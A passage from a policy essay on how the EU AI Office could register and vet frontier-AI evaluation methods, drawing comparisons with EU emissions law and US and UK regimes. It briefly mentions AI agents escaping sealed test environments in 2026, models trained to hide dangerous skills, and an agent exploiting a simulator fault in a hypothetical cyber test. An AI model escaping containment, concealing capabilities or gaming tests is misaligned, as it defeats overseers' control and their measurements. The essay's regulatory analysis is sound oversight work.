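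Uncertainty about the Act's scope and a shortage of staff could delay such a decision. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, puts the unit that supervises the most advanced models at 37 officials. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, has said that the Commission has tools to make companies use state-of-the-art methods. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to use those tools, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what companies claim.

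### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office has made more progress on who may test a model than on how to test it. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants gave positive feedback, raised concerns, asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and management independence.

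The AI Office describes the resulting report as its current view, which may change as the field develops. The report is therefore guidance that companies would be wise to read before hiring an evaluator, but it doesn't establish that a qualified evaluator's method is good.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) favoured applicants with experience of evaluating models or a record of influential work on the subject. These applicants know most about what an evaluator needs, but many of their organisations could later be scored under the same system. Those organisations would benefit from criteria that they already meet and newcomers don't. Publishing the changes each organisation proposes to the criteria would let others see whether the criteria moved in its favour.

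A second workshop, planned for January 2027, is closer to the memo's process. Its subject is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals, which the AI Office will combine into one document for participants to comment on before they meet. The stated aim is to exchange views on the state of the art. The workshop would be a good first trial for a register, in which the AI Office could publish which proposals it accepts, for which risks and why, instead of another list of views.

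### How the EU does this for factory emissions

EU environmental law has a similar problem because it requires industrial plants to use the "best available techniques" for limiting pollution, and those techniques keep improving. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 sets up a procedure for identifying them, and a European Commission bureau in Seville manages it.

For each industry, the bureau brings together a working group from national governments, companies and environmental organisations. Plant operators fill in questionnaires on their plants' emissions, techniques and operating conditions. The bureau drafts a reference document from the data, and the group comments on it and tries to agree on conclusions at a final meeting. Members can have their dissent recorded if they support it with technical or economic evidence.

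The conclusions include emission ranges that a plant can achieve with the best techniques. National governments vote on the conclusions in a committee, and the Commission then adopts them as a legal decision. Local authorities must set limits in each plant's permit that keep its emissions within these ranges during normal operation. They can grant an exception if a plant's location or technical features would make the costs of meeting the ranges disproportionate to the benefits. Plants have four years to adjust.

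The emission level is the main binding requirement on a plant. The conclusions state that the listed techniques are neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so a plant may use another technique that protects the environment at least as well.

The procedure is slow. For large power plants, work began in 2011, the Commission adopted the conclusions in 2017, and existing plants had until 2021 to comply. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2021 because the Commission had used the wrong voting rule. The court kept the conclusions in force until the Commission could adopt them again, which it did later that year.

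Environmental groups have criticised industry's influence. In 2015, Greenpeace reported that more than half of the members of the working group on large power plants worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups, and that some of these members sat in national delegations. Industry also supplies most of the data, and local authorities have tended to choose the lenient end of the permitted ranges. A 2024 revision of the directive requires authorities to set the strictest limits a plant can achieve.

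Defenders of the procedure can reply that only operators have the data, and that conclusions written without them might require things no plant could do. This is a good reason to include company engineers in the discussions, but not to let them represent governments. AI regulators could likewise collect company data in a common format but keep company staff out of the group that judges it.

The harder difference is that AI tests have no common unit of measurement. An inspector can put an instrument in a chimney and compare any two filters in milligrams per cubic metre, but it is difficult to establish that an unlisted AI test is "at least as good" as a listed one. One partial substitute would be to run both tests on a set of AI models that researchers have trained to have a known dangerous skill and to hide it. The new test would count as equivalent if it found the skill at least as often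 as the listed test did. This would measure how well a test detects a skill, but not how well it predicts harm.

### Who decides in the United States and Britain

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Each company chooses which standards and practices to use, and the law doesn't create a body to approve its choice. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks the law's disclosure rules or fails to follow its own framework. Either violation is much easier to prove than a flaw in the company's methods, but a company can comply by making few or weak commitments in its framework and meeting them.

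New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. It adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could become influential by publishing comparisons of how well companies explain their methods, even if it approves none of them.

Illinois's audit law brings in an outside auditor, but the company still decides what counts as good practice if the auditor checks only whether it kept its promises. An auditor who also judges whether the promised method was adequate takes over part of that decision and needs a standard to judge by. Without a shared standard, companies could look for the most lenient auditor.

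The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to impose methods on developers, so it mainly sets good practice for its own work. In October 2025, the government paid for an outside review of the institute's risk assessment methods. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025) records a £63,542.92 contract with the Paris organisation SaferAI and gives "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the reason for not inviting other bids.

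Few regulators submit their own methods for outside review, and this review took few resources. But the reviewer, SaferAI, had a method of its own, because its staff led the development of scenario-based simulation. That may have been hard to avoid with so few specialists available. A second reviewer from nuclear safety or insurance would have been a useful check.

| System | Who chooses the method | Who can reject it |
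|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company, which must record its reasons | The AI Office, subject to the courts |
| California's SB 53 | The company, drawing on standards and industry consensus | Nobody in advance, though the attorney general can enforce the company's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | The oversight office can press for better explanations |
| Illinois's audit law | The company | The auditor, if the audit covers the quality of the method |
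| UK institute's review | The institute, for its own assessments | The institute, after hearing the reviewer |

The phrase "industry-consensus" in California's law is close to the Code's definition of best practice, which depends on acceptance by providers. A company that sells in both California and the EU could therefore satisfy California with a widely used method that the AI Office rejects. If the AI Office kept a public register, however, companies might cite its entries in their American frameworks, and European decisions would influence American practice without a treaty.

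### One cyber test from submission to retirement

Suppose a university group develops a test in which an AI agent tries to break into a simulated company network while automated defences respond. The group claims the test distinguishes between AI models that score alike on a public benchmark. The timetable and figures below are invented.

The group submits the test through a secure channel. The public part of the file covers the test's purpose, cost and results, while a restricted part describes the weaknesses built into the network. The AI Office publishes a summary, invites objections and appoints three assessors who have no stake in this test or a rival one.

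Over the next three months, two outside teams repeat the test on the same AI model. The agent succeeds in 11 of 50 runs for the first team and nine of 50 for the second, compared with ten in the original study. A developer then reads the records of the first team's runs and finds that in six of the 11 successes, the agent used a fault in the simulation software that no real network would have. Repeating the test did not reveal the fault because every team had used the same software.

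The group repairs the software, and the agent now succeeds in five of 50 runs, or 10 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 3 to 22 per cent, which is too wide for many decisions, so the assessors ask for 200 runs. If the rate stays at 10 per cent, the interval will narrow to about 6 to 15 per cent.

Another developer objects that the test takes three weeks and costs €150,000 per AI model. The assessors partly accept this objection and require the test only for models that score above a stated threshold on the cheap benchmark, because weaker models almost never succeed on the simulated network.

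Seven months after submission, the AI Office adds the test to the register. The entry lists the test as evidence of an AI model's ability to break into a small firm's network with ordinary defences, but not of how many criminals will try. Companies whose models exceed the benchmark score must use the test or explain why another method is at least as good. The entry also includes the objections, the assessors' replies and the conditions for withdrawing the test.

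Companies get six months to adapt. A company two weeks from a release may finish its assessment with the older test, but must run the new one before the six months are over. The AI Office doesn't penalise companies for using the older test before the deadline. It can shorten the period if early results reveal an urgent danger.

Two years later, the leading AI models succeed in more than 90 per cent of runs, which meets one of the conditions for withdrawal. The AI Office keeps the test for screening weaker models but withdraws it as evidence about the strongest ones. The old entry stays public so that readers of earlier safety reports can see what the scores meant.

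### When experts remain split

Suppose the assessors disagree. Half of the experts they consult think the simulated network is realistic enough, and the other half think its defences are too simple. The AI Office still has to judge companies' reports in the meantime.

Regulators can usefully separate methods that companies *must* use from methods they *may* use. They can list a disputed test on the register as permitted but not required. A company may rely on such a test if it explains the objection and why its conclusion still holds. This works well when a less disputed alternative exists.

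When every available method is disputed and the possible harm is severe, the AI Office can require a company to use two methods, one preferred by each side. If the two lead to different decisions, the company should keep the stricter safeguards until it can explain the difference. Because any critic with a pessimistic test could otherwise delay a release, the rule should cover only methods that assessors consider defensible, and the AI Office should set a date for reviewing the stricter safeguards.

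The right next step also depends on what divides the experts. If they dispute whether the test's defences are realistic, the AI Office could pay for a study that compares the test with attacks on a real firm, with the firm's consent. If they agree that the test misses one dangerous model in ten and disagree only about whether that is acceptable, the AI Office has to decide that itself, in public.

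Regulators should be more cautious about imposing penalties than about ordering further testing. Fining a company for using a method that respected experts supported when the company chose it would be unfair and hard to defend in court. The AI Office could still require a better test for the next release. A company that didn't record the reasons for its choice, or left out the experts who disagreed, would have a much weaker defence.

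### Fast updates and legal certainty

Vague rules last longer than specific ones but leave companies unsure how to comply. Formal standards would add detail, but interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* notes that these can take years. According to the compliance firm Dastra, the Code is due for review at least every two years. That is too slow for a benchmark that may be saturated within months.

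The triggers from Jackson and colleagues' workshop could speed this up if each led to a defined action. When a much more capable AI model appears, the AI Office would check whether the register's tests can still measure it. A saturated benchmark would stop counting as evidence about strong models without a new vote. If an assumption failed, every entry that depends on it would be suspended.

In 2026, some AI agents escaped from test environments that evaluators had assumed were sealed. A register of the assumptions behind each test could have shown within hours which other cyber tests relied on similar isolation.

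Companies can fairly object that they need to plan. Training and testing take months, and changing a requirement halfway through wastes money and may also delay safeguards. Part of the answer is that the law already requires "at least" the state of the art, which can change whether or not anyone publishes a register. With a dated entry, companies can see what changed and when the change applies.

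This answer assumes that the AI Office has judged the change correctly. Ordinary changes could take effect on two fixed dates a year, after a comment period, to limit the damage from mistakes. The AI Office would also need an emergency procedure for dangerous faults. The Office would have to give written reasons, and a suspension would lapse after 60 days unless the Office confirmed it with advice from the Scientific Panel. Companies could challenge the decision in court.

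The more legal force an entry has, the slower its procedure should be. The AI Office can change guidance quickly because companies may depart from it if they give reasons. A presumption or binding rule takes away one side's chance to argue, so it needs wider consultation and stronger evidence. The annulled decision on power plants shows that even a technically sound rule can fail if the regulator gets the procedure wrong.

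### Whether an approved list holds back better methods

Once a register exists, a cautious compliance officer will choose the listed test, even if the company's researchers have a better one. Developers may also train their models to do well on that test, and researchers may stop working on problems that seem solved once a method is listed. The inventors of a listed method may gain prestige and contracts, which would give them a reason to oppose its replacement.

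One response is to have no list and judge each company's method on its merits. This rules out no method in advance, but it favours large companies that can afford to argue with the AI Office. Companies also wouldn't know which methods would be accepted, so they may simply copy their competitors. An unwritten list of what the AI Office has accepted before would probably emerge anyway, known only to the companies and their lawyers.

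A public register of methods is better if it makes departing from them easy. Each entry should expire after, say, 18 months unless the method's supporters show that it still works. The entry should also state the method's known weaknesses, so that researchers can see what to improve. The AI Office could let a company replace part of a required test with an experimental one, as long as the company runs enough of the old test for comparison and shares the results. EU emissions law similarly lets authorities temporarily relax some limits while a plant tries an emerging technique.

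Evaluators should keep several versions of each test secret and change them between releases, so that developers gain less from training models for the test. They should also continue open-ended testing.

A company may still fear being punished for finding more risk than its competitors. If it uses a new test that detects a danger the listed test misses, it will face questions that its competitors don't. The AI Office should then ask the other companies to run the new test too, so that the company that first used it isn't the only one to face questions.
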